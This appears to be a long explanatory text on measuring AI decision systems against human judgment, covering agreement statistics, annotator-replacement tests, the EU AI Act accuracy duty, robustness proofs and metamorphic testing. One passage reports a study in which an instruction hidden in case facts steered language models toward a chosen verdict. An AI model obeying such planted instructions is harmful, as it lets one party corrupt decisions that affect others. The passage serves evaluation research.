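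In Berry's example, a program searches 1,000 images for stop signs, which appear in 200 of them. It returns 400 images, of which 190 have signs, so its recall is 190/200 = 95% and its precision is 190/400 = 47.5%. Plain agreement would be a poor guide here, because the program classifies 780 of the 1,000 images correctly, while a program that returned nothing would classify 800 correctly.

Whether these scores are acceptable depends on what happens to the 400 images. Suppose people check them and use the ones with signs to train another program. The checkers spend some time on the 210 false alarms, but they look at 400 images instead of 1,000, a 60% reduction that Berry calls "summarization". They find a sign in about half of the images they check, instead of a fifth.

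If the same program ran in a self-driving car, nobody would have time to check an image before the car braked. More than half of its stops would be for signs that do not exist, and drivers behind might run into it. Berry concludes that the low precision tolerable in the first setting is intolerable in the car, although the program and its scores are the same.

The recall standard is less flexible, because checking the 400 images cannot recover the 10 signs that the program missed. Berry guesses that people would achieve about 99% recall on this task, but says this needs to be tested. If he is right, the program's 95% recall falls short of his standard even for collecting training images.

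Several programs together may do better than one. Berry describes a start-up whose medical programs each have high precision but find no more than half of what they should. Since they mostly find different things, he recommends running them all and combining the results. For example, if two programs each find a different 90 of 200 problems and raise 2 different false alarms, together they have a recall of 90% and a precision of 98%.

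The same reasoning applies to the housing grant. If the system only picks out promising applications for a caseworker to read first, low precision wastes some of the caseworker's time. If the office automatically refuses everyone the system does not pick out, low recall means families lose money they were entitled to, and no caseworker sees their files.

Berry accepts that the final decision takes judgment, for instance when a system beats one threshold and just misses the other. An easier problem to fix is that his way of measuring the human level favors the experts, because their own answers are part of the reference. Suppose three caseworkers, each right 85% of the time with independent errors, make the reference by majority vote. Each agrees with it on 87% of files. An outside system that is also right 85% of the time agrees with it on only 81%. To match the caseworkers' score, the system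 would have to be right 92% of the time.

### When the system is better than the experts

In *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, Lehner argues that measuring a system by its agreement with experts assumes that the experts are more accurate than the system. He cites research in which simple algorithms often beat experts at complex judgments. He also points out that experts often disagree on hard problems, and that about the only way to raise their agreement is to select easier cases, which no longer represent D.

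Lehner treats each expert's answer as fallible evidence about a hidden right answer, as Dawid and Skene do, but he assumes that all the experts are equally accurate. His method has four steps:

1. Estimate the experts' accuracy from how often they agree with each other.
2. Estimate how common each answer really is.
3. Use Bayes' theorem to work out how probable each answer is for every case.
4. Compare the system's answers with the most probable ones, allowing for the chance that these are wrong.

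With N possible answers and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, two experts who are each right with probability c agree with probability

c² + (1 − c)² / (N − 1).

In Lehner's example, four experts sort ten cases into four categories, and 20 of the 60 pairs of answers match. Agreement of 33% implies that each expert is right only half of the time. His version of kappa, which takes chance agreement to be one in four, is 0.11, far below the 0.7 that researchers usually require. His method still estimates the system's accuracy, at 73%. Ten cases are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows how a system can be rated more accurate than the experts whose answers were used to judge it.

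The calculation is simpler for yes/no decisions. Suppose caseworkers agree with each other on 74.5% of files. If they err independently and are right more often than not, each must be right 85% of the time. If the system agrees with a typical caseworker on 81.5% of files, its accuracy is 95% by the earlier formula. The city would then have good evidence that the system is more accurate than any of its caseworkers, even without knowing the right answer for any file.

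In simulations, Lehner found that fifty cases and three experts often gave reasonable estimates, even when the system was much more accurate than the experts. But this result depends heavily on his assumptions. If the caseworkers in the example made identical errors, they would agree on every file, and the method would put their accuracy at 100%. A perfect system would then score 85% and look worse than they do. Lehner also assumes that every case has exactly one correct answer, which may not be true of "reasonable effort". His objection is strongest where experts can be wrong about a fact, such as a tumour's type.

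### Testing whether a system can replace a person

The alternative annotator test prevents the experts' own answers from giving them an advantage. Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed it for researchers who want a language model to label data in place of people (*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). It needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 cases.

The tester leaves out one person at a time and, for each case, compares how well the model and that person match the others. Suppose the city tests its grant system this way on 100 files and leaves out caseworker A. The system matches B and C better than A does on 12 files, worse on 8, and equally well on 80. The system therefore does at least as well as A on 92% of files, and A does at least as well as the system on 88%.

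The tester then checks whether the system's figure is significantly higher than A's minus a margin, which reflects the lower cost of using a model. The system's four-point lead over A could easily be chance if there is no margin, but with a margin of 10 points the system clearly beats A. The tester repeats this for B and C and corrects for having run several tests. The system passes if it beats at least half of the people.

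Whether a system passes can depend on the margin. If the system did better on 8 files and worse on 12, it would fail against A with a margin of 10 points but pass with a margin of 20. A pass therefore does not always mean the system is as good as a person.

Calderon and colleagues tried six language models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of the datasets, but this is less impressive because they tried up to 24 combinations on each.

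*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, later removed the requirement that the same people label every case. The test repeatedly draws a random sample of cases and at least three human answers for each, replaces one of these answers with the model's, and measures whether agreement within the group falls. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by at most 10%. If the group's chance-corrected agreement is 0.60, for example, it may fall to 0.56.

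Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With the best of five prompting techniques for each model, they passed in 95, or 47%. About 100 cases were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues advise against using it when agreement among humans is below 0.2, because there is too little shared judgment for a model to preserve.

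These tests partly answer Lehner's objection. If caseworkers are right 85% of the time and err independently, any two of them agree on 74.5% of files, while a perfect system agrees with each of them on 85%. It passes easily, even though its score against any one caseworker looks mediocre. But a system that shares the caseworkers' mistakes still has an advantage. Omar and colleagues also warn that a model can pass without being aligned with a smaller group of annotators. If only one caseworker in ten understands disability cases, a system could pass by agreeing with the other nine.

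### From a score to a requirement

An organisation that buys a system needs to turn such scores into a decision. ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard for the quality of AI systems, includes functional correctness in its list of qualities. Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, observe that the standard remains general, so its users still have to choose measures and thresholds. They propose a procedure:

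1. Agree on a limit with the people who need the system, such as "at least 85% agreement with the caseworker".
2. Divide the cases into groups that may affect performance, and draw a random sample from each in proportion to its real size.
3. Draw 1,000 new samples from the test results, with repetition, and recalculate the score each time. This technique, called bootstrapping, gives a range of plausible values for the true score.
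4. Divide the distance between the average score and the limit by the distance between the average score and the bottom of the range.

The result is a capability index, which they adapted from quality control in manufacturing. They consider a system unacceptable if the index is below 1 and excellent if it is above 2.

Suppose the limit is 85% and the system agrees with the caseworker on 90% of files. With 100 files, the range extends about 5.9 points below the average, so the index is 5/5.9 = 0.85 and the system fails. With 300 files, the range extends only 3.4 points below, and the index is about 1.5. Reaching an index of 2 would take about 550 files. The city would be right to trust the same score more if it came from more files.

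The index can't be calculated when a system makes no errors in the test. If all 300 results are correct, every new sample drawn from them is also perfect, so the range has no width and the last step divides by zero. The earlier calculation is more informative here, since it shows that the disagreement rate could still be as high as 1%.

Albertini and colleagues applied the procedure to two commercial systems. The first estimates the free space on the deck of an offshore platform from a photograph. An expert set an acceptable range for each image, and the system's estimate had to fall within it on at least 70% of images, so this was a statistical test of membership in A(x). The second system had to catch at least 98% of fraudulent card payments. Only the fraudulent payments in a sample test this requirement, and if 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a random sample of 100,000 contains about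 100.

Four practitioners who saw the results considered the approach suitable. Their approval suggests that companies could use the procedure but does not show that systems with a high index fail less often.

### The accuracy duty in the EU AI Act

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act will soon require developers to design high-risk AI systems that achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers will also have to state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy and the measures they used, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

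The article does not set a numerical level of accuracy. According to the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define accuracy. A flexible rule makes sense for a law that covers both medical devices and credit checks, and Berry's stop signs show why one threshold would not suit every use. But this flexibility also leaves developers free to report agreement with a weak reference as accuracy.

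The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amendment that took effect on 27 July, as described in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It now starts on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which the National Law Review says include employment, education and credit assessment. It starts on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

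Current reporting of AI test results suggests that many developers will have to disclose more than they do now. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined over 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

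Most of those results come from general benchmarks, but a buyer of decision support needs the same kind of detail. If the instructions for a grant system state that it is "95% accurate", the city cannot interpret the figure without knowing who supplied the reference answers, how many files they judged, and how the developer chose those files.

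## Testing consistency where no human answer is available

An agreement rate covers only cases that somebody has judged. To test a system on other inputs, a tester can take a case with a known answer, change it in a way that should not affect the answer, and check whether the output stays the same. This requires no new human judgment, but it assumes that people would have given the changed case the same answer.

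### Extending one human answer to similar inputs

Sun and colleagues use such a test in place of their ideal, a network that matches human perception on every image. They start with a finite set of correctly labelled images. A new image x′ passes if the set contains an image x that is close to x′ and the network gives both the same label. Two images are close if

‖x − x′‖ₚ ≤ b,

where b is a limit the tester chooses and p selects a way of measuring distance. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and two pixels change, one by 0.3 and the other by 0.4. The L₁ distance adds the changes and gives 0.7. The L₂ distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, is 0.5. The L∞ distance is the largest single change, 0.4. Researchers also use L₀, the number of pixels that changed, which is 2. Sun and colleagues remark that nobody agrees on which measure is best.

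One label can cover a huge number of images this way. A standard image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with 256 possible shades. If every pixel may change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, each has at least 26 permitted values. The label then covers at least 26⁷⁸⁴ images, a number with more than 1,100 digits.

The test also finds faults that don't show up in ordinary accuracy scores. Sun and colleagues trained ten networks that each labelled at least 97% of ordinary digits correctly, then used a program to search for pairs of images that would expose faults. Depending on the network and the search method, 2.4% to 21.1% of the pairs it produced were close together but received different labels. The rate would be far lower for ordinary images, which aren't chosen to expose faults.

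As written, the test has two loopholes. First, it compares the network's outputs with each other, so a network that mislabels x passes if it gives x′ the same wrong label. Testers can prevent this by starting only from images that the network labels correctly. Second, an image close to both a labelled 3 and a labelled 8 passes with either label.

### What a proof of local robustness guarantees

Sun and colleagues' test checks one new image at a time. Local robustness is the same requirement for all images near x at once. A system f is locally robust at x, within distance d, if

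f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ d.

Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020), in *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, call the largest such d the robustness radius. The exact radius is extremely difficult to calculate for large inputs, but they show how to find a distance that is guaranteed not to exceed it. Suppose a network scores a scan 0.8 for benign and 0.2 for malignant, a lead of 0.6. If the lead changes by at most 3 per unit of distance, it cannot fall to zero in a distance of less than 0.6/3 = 0.2, so no scan closer than that can get the other label. The true radius may be larger, because the lead may shrink more slowly.

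A proof like this covers every input within the distance, which no random sample can do. But it guarantees only that the output stays the same. To conclude that the output is also right, a tester needs three premises:

1. f(x′) = f(x), which the proof establishes.
2. f(x) = H(x), which a person's answer for x establishes.
3. H(x) = H(x′), meaning that human judgment does not change within the chosen distance.

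Together, the premises imply that f(x′) = H(x′). Testers often leave the third premise unstated, though Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) state it explicitly in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. This premise is a claim about people, so mathematical analysis of the network cannot prove it.

### The ways a system and a person can come apart

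Xu and colleagues start with an input x on which the network and a person give the same definite answer, then list what can happen when someone alters it to x′. The network and the person can each keep that answer, switch to another, or be undecided. The network counts as undecided if its top label does not lead the others by more than a set margin.

| | Person is undecided | Person gives the same answer | Person gives a different answer |
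|---|---|---|---|
| **System is undecided** | No obvious error | Uncertainty example | Uncertainty example |
| **System gives the same answer** | Adversarial example | No obvious error | Invariant example |
| **System gives a different answer** | Adversarial example | Adversarial example | No obvious error |

In an adversarial example, the network confidently changes its answer when a person would not, or gives a confident answer when a person could not decide. In an invariant example, the right answer changes but the network keeps the old one. In an uncertainty example, a person can easily decide but the network cannot.

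"No obvious error" is weaker than "correct". In the bottom right cell, the doctor may have changed from "benign" to "malignant" while the network changed from "benign" to "cyst", so the network is still wrong. This cannot happen with only two possible answers, as in the housing grant.

Local robustness rules out the top and bottom rows of the table, which removes four of the six errors but leaves the two in the middle row. A locally robust grant system could keep recommending "refuse" after the applicant's explanation became illegible, when a caseworker would no longer know what to decide, or after a change that should have earned the applicant a grant. Ruling out the whole bottom row also prevents the system from changing its answer even when the caseworker changes theirs.

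### Changes that people notice and the network ignores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, 2019) and Tramèr and colleagues tested the third premise by looking for invariant examples. Both groups used handwritten digits because these were the only images on which researchers had built strongly robust networks.

Their program took a digit, such as an 8, and rotated, shifted and resized images of other digits until one, perhaps a 3, nearly matched it. The program then copied across only the pixels that made the difference. Successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. A second method changed any number of pixels, but each by no more than 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand.

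Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of people agreed on a new digit.

| Alteration | Images on which people changed their answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A few pixels | 55% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, by program | 21% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by program | 37% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

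The 55% and 21% may be too high. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 and 14 images out of 100 for the same two alterations, and its outcome counts add up to 100 with 48 but not with 55. Even at the lower figures, the premise often fails.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network that other researchers had proved would keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 images that the program had altered by up to 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was correct, but it showed only that the network's label would stay the same, and the alterations had changed the right answer.

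It is less certain that training a network to be robust makes this problem worse. In the 2020 paper, an ordinary network agreed with people on 80% of the successful few-pixel alterations, while a network designed to resist such alterations agreed on 38%. Agreement also fell as networks were trained to withstand larger changes. In the 2019 paper, however, the ordinary network agreed with people on only 54%, and one of the robust networks on 58%. Some of these percentages are based on a few dozen images or fewer.

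A smaller distance limit would avoid many of these failures, but sometimes no limit works. Jacobsen and colleagues altered a photograph of a tennis ball in two ways. Removing the ball changed the image by an L₂ distance of 23.2, while adding noise that people could hardly see changed it by 24.3. Any limit large enough to allow the noise would also allow removing the ball.

A better measure of distance is also hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues consider a measure that matches human judgment perfectly, so that each image is closer to every image with the same label than to any image with a different label. Anyone who had this measure could label every new image correctly by collecting one labelled example of each digit and using the label of the nearest example. Constructing the measure is therefore as hard as solving the original task, and a tester who could do it would not need the test.

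Later work on images has narrowed the gap between networks and people without closing it. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) generated images that leave a network's response unchanged and asked people to sort them into twelve categories. It reports strong correlations with human perception for all the robust networks it tested, but for only some of the standard ones. Even so, changes that did not affect one type of robust network still had some effect on human observers. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies very large changes that leave a network's answer the same, and calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps with these.

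### Why distance means little for a logical decision

The natural distance between two housing-grant files is the number of facts on which they differ. Suppose the city requires local robustness at a distance of 1. A file that deserves the grant has 30 neighbours, one for each fact that could change. In at least seven of them, the applicant fails a plain condition and must be refused. A correct system therefore cannot be locally robust at any file that deserves the grant.

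If the city required that the recommendation for any file stay the same when one fact changes, the system would have to give everyone the same recommendation. A tester can turn any file into any other by changing at most 30 facts, one at a time, and the recommendation could not change at any step.

The number of words or letters changed in a written file is also a poor measure of how much the change matters. Deleting "not" from "she did not turn down the job" removes only three letters but reverses the meaning, while a caseworker could rewrite a whole page without changing anything that matters.

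### Metamorphic relations

For decisions like these, a tester can use what people know about particular changes. A metamorphic relation is a rule that links the outputs for related inputs, and a tester can check it without knowing the right answer to either. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces the method to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu, and writes a relation as

Rᵢ ⇒ Rₒ.

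A metamorphic relation states that if the inputs stand in relation Rᵢ, the outputs must stand in relation Rₒ. For example, a program that squares numbers must give the same result for 12.7 and −12.7, whatever that result is. Local robustness is also a metamorphic relation, in which Rᵢ is "within distance d" and Rₒ is "equal".

Suppose the grant system reads letters and notes instead of a table of yes/no facts. The city could require the following:

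1. Reordering the documents in a file does not change the recommendation.
2. Rewording a fact without changing its meaning does not change the recommendation.
3. Satisfying one more condition, with everything else the same, never turns a grant into a refusal.

The third relation is more useful for conditions that need judgment than for plain ones. The grant requires all ten conditions, so the system should refuse any applicant who fails one. If it approves an applicant who fails a plain condition, the tester can find the mistake from the file alone. For a condition that needs judgment, the tester can add a fact that can only help the applicant, without having to know whether the applicant met the condition before or after the change.

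Suppose an applicant meets the seven plain conditions, looks after a small child, and sent three job applications last month. The system recommends "grant". The tester then changes only the number of applications, from three to six, and the system recommends "refuse".

| Right answer with three applications | Right answer with six | What the system got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Grant | The second file |
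| Refuse | Refuse | The first file |
| Refuse | Grant | Both files |
| Grant | Refuse | Nothing, but the relation excludes this case |

At least one of the two recommendations is wrong, although no caseworker has decided either file. Asking a caseworker about the file with three applications may show which. If the caseworker would grant it, the system was wrong to refuse the other file. If the caseworker would refuse it, the system was wrong to grant it, and somebody still has to decide the file with six.

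A system trained on past decisions could easily behave like this. Perhaps most past applicants who sent many applications did so after turning down a job, and caseworkers refused them for turning it down. The system may then have learned to associate many applications with refusal.

Metamorphic relations can also extend a few human answers to many files. Suppose a caseworker grants a file in which eight facts count against the applicant. Changing any combination of the eight in the applicant's favour produces 2⁸ = 256 files, including the original, and the third relation requires a grant for all of them. Similarly, if the caseworker refuses a file, the relation requires a refusal for every file that differs only in having fewer facts in the applicant's favour.

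This test works only if people agree on which facts help an applicant, so it should leave out facts like car ownership. Owning a car might count against a claim of hardship, or make three job applications look like a poor effort because more jobs are within reach, but it might also show that the applicant is prepared to travel for work.

Caseworkers may also break the relations. If the first document in a file sways a caseworker, reordering the documents can change H(x). A system that copied this caseworker perfectly would fail the first relation, even though it would be correct under the definition that requires a match on every input. The city could reasonably still require the relation to hold, since a grant should not depend on the order of the paperwork. It would then hold the system to a standard that its own caseworkers do not always meet.

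### False alarms and random variation

In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran the largest study of this kind on language models, with 549,548 tests of 36 relations on three models. The tasks included answering questions and judging whether a text was positive or negative. The models violated the relations in 18% of tests on average, with rates from 0 to 80% depending on the relation. GPT-4 had the lowest average rate, at 14%.

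Terragni reports that a manual check of 937 of these violations found only about 62% to be real errors. In the others, for example, the change had accidentally altered the meaning, or the outputs differed but were both acceptable. If 62% held for all the violations, the rate of real errors would be about 11%.

A model may also give different answers to the same question by chance. Suppose a system recommends "grant" for a certain file 90% of the time. If a tester submits the identical file twice, the two recommendations will differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. A tester who reworded the file between submissions might mistake this chance variation for an effect of the wording.

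*JudgeSense* (2026) measures the two effects separately in 25 language models that evaluate other models' outputs. It compares how often a model gives the same answer when a question is repeated exactly and when it is reworded. Answers were less consistent after rewording than after exact repetition in almost every combination of model and task. An applicant can lose a grant because of either kind of inconsistency, but a developer would fix them differently.

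### Tests on legal and medical decisions

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, gave language models the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated a particular article of the human rights convention. When the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning, five models changed their verdicts in 13.8 to 23.3% of cases. There were only 30 cases per model, so the highest rate amounts to seven changed verdicts, and the true rate for that model could be from about 10 to 42%.

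In another test, the facts contained a hidden instruction to find a violation, disguised as a note from the court registry. The models gave that verdict in 73.3 to 96.4% of cases. Half of the cases were real violations, so an accurate model that ignored the note would have given the same verdict about half of the time. The excess over 50% is therefore a better guide to the note's effect than the full figure. For a grant system, the equivalent would be an applicant who adds a sentence telling the system to approve the application.

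Some relations require the answer to change. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 15 models about 138 insurance disputes, each in nine forms. In one form they asked whether the policyholder was covered, and in another whether the policyholder was not covered, so a consistent model had to reverse its answer. Other forms only swapped the order of "yes" and "no". They found that slight changes of format could lead to very different conclusions, and warn that a litigant could exploit this by choosing the wording.

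*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) uses a design close to that of the housing grant. It includes questions about eligibility for 50 US government benefits, and each question contains all the facts the model needs. If two versions with the same facts get different answers, missing information cannot explain the difference.

Tests of medical AI can check the hidden premise by also giving the altered cases to people. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues did this with written descriptions of patients in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026). They swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the patient sound more emotional or less certain. Five language models and ten physicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. Three physicians judged each version given to physicians, and no physician saw two versions of the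 same case. The physicians' majority answer for the original version was the reference standard.

On the original descriptions, GPT-4o matched the reference 91.7% of the time, slightly more than the physicians' 90.5%. When patients sounded more emotional, its score fell by about 10 points. Some of that fall could have been justified if the new wording suggested a more serious illness. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. The models still lost 1.3 to 14.2 points on average, depending on the model, while the physicians gained 0.8.

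This selection favours the physicians because it drops every case on which their majority answer changed, but it does not explain the models' losses. Those losses may understate how often the models changed their answers. GPT-4o's loss of 3.6 points on the selected cases, for example, could result from becoming wrong on 8% of them and right on another 4.4%. Gourabathina and colleagues caution that an unchanged yes/no answer does not prove that the two descriptions are medically equivalent. Newer models may be more consistent than these five.

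In an earlier study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a language model turned patient descriptions into conversations and then into summaries. The 36 medical students who read these versions recommended more care at home and fewer tests than for the originals, while four language models' recommendations did not shift in this way. The rewriting may have hidden or played down some clinical information. If so, the students may have been right to change their answers, and a test that required the same answer would have given the models credit for missing the difference.

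### A system that always refuses

A system that refuses every applicant passes all three housing-grant relations. Its recommendation stays the same when a tester reorders the documents or rewords a fact, and it never turns a grant into a refusal because it never recommends a grant. A system that grants every application also passes. The two systems give opposite recommendations on every file, so at least one is wrong each time, but these tests can't show which, however many are run.

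The city could add a relation that requires the recommendation to change. If an applicant who deserves the grant moves out of the city, the recommendation must go from "grant" to "refuse". This catches a system that grants everything. To catch a system that refuses everything, the tester needs to know that the applicant deserved the grant before moving, which requires a human answer. Sadhu and colleagues also rely on known answers. They select cases in which the court found a violation of exactly one of two articles, so a model has to change its verdict when asked about the other article.

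Less extreme systems can pass for the same reason. Suppose a system never accepts caring for a small child as a reason for turning down a job. It applies this rule to every file, whatever the order or wording, and never penalises an applicant for an extra fact in their favour. It is therefore perfectly consistent, even though it refuses parents who should get the grant. A caseworker has to decide at least one such parent's file to expose the mistake. The relations can then extend that decision to the same file in any order or wording, and to files with more facts in the parent's favour.
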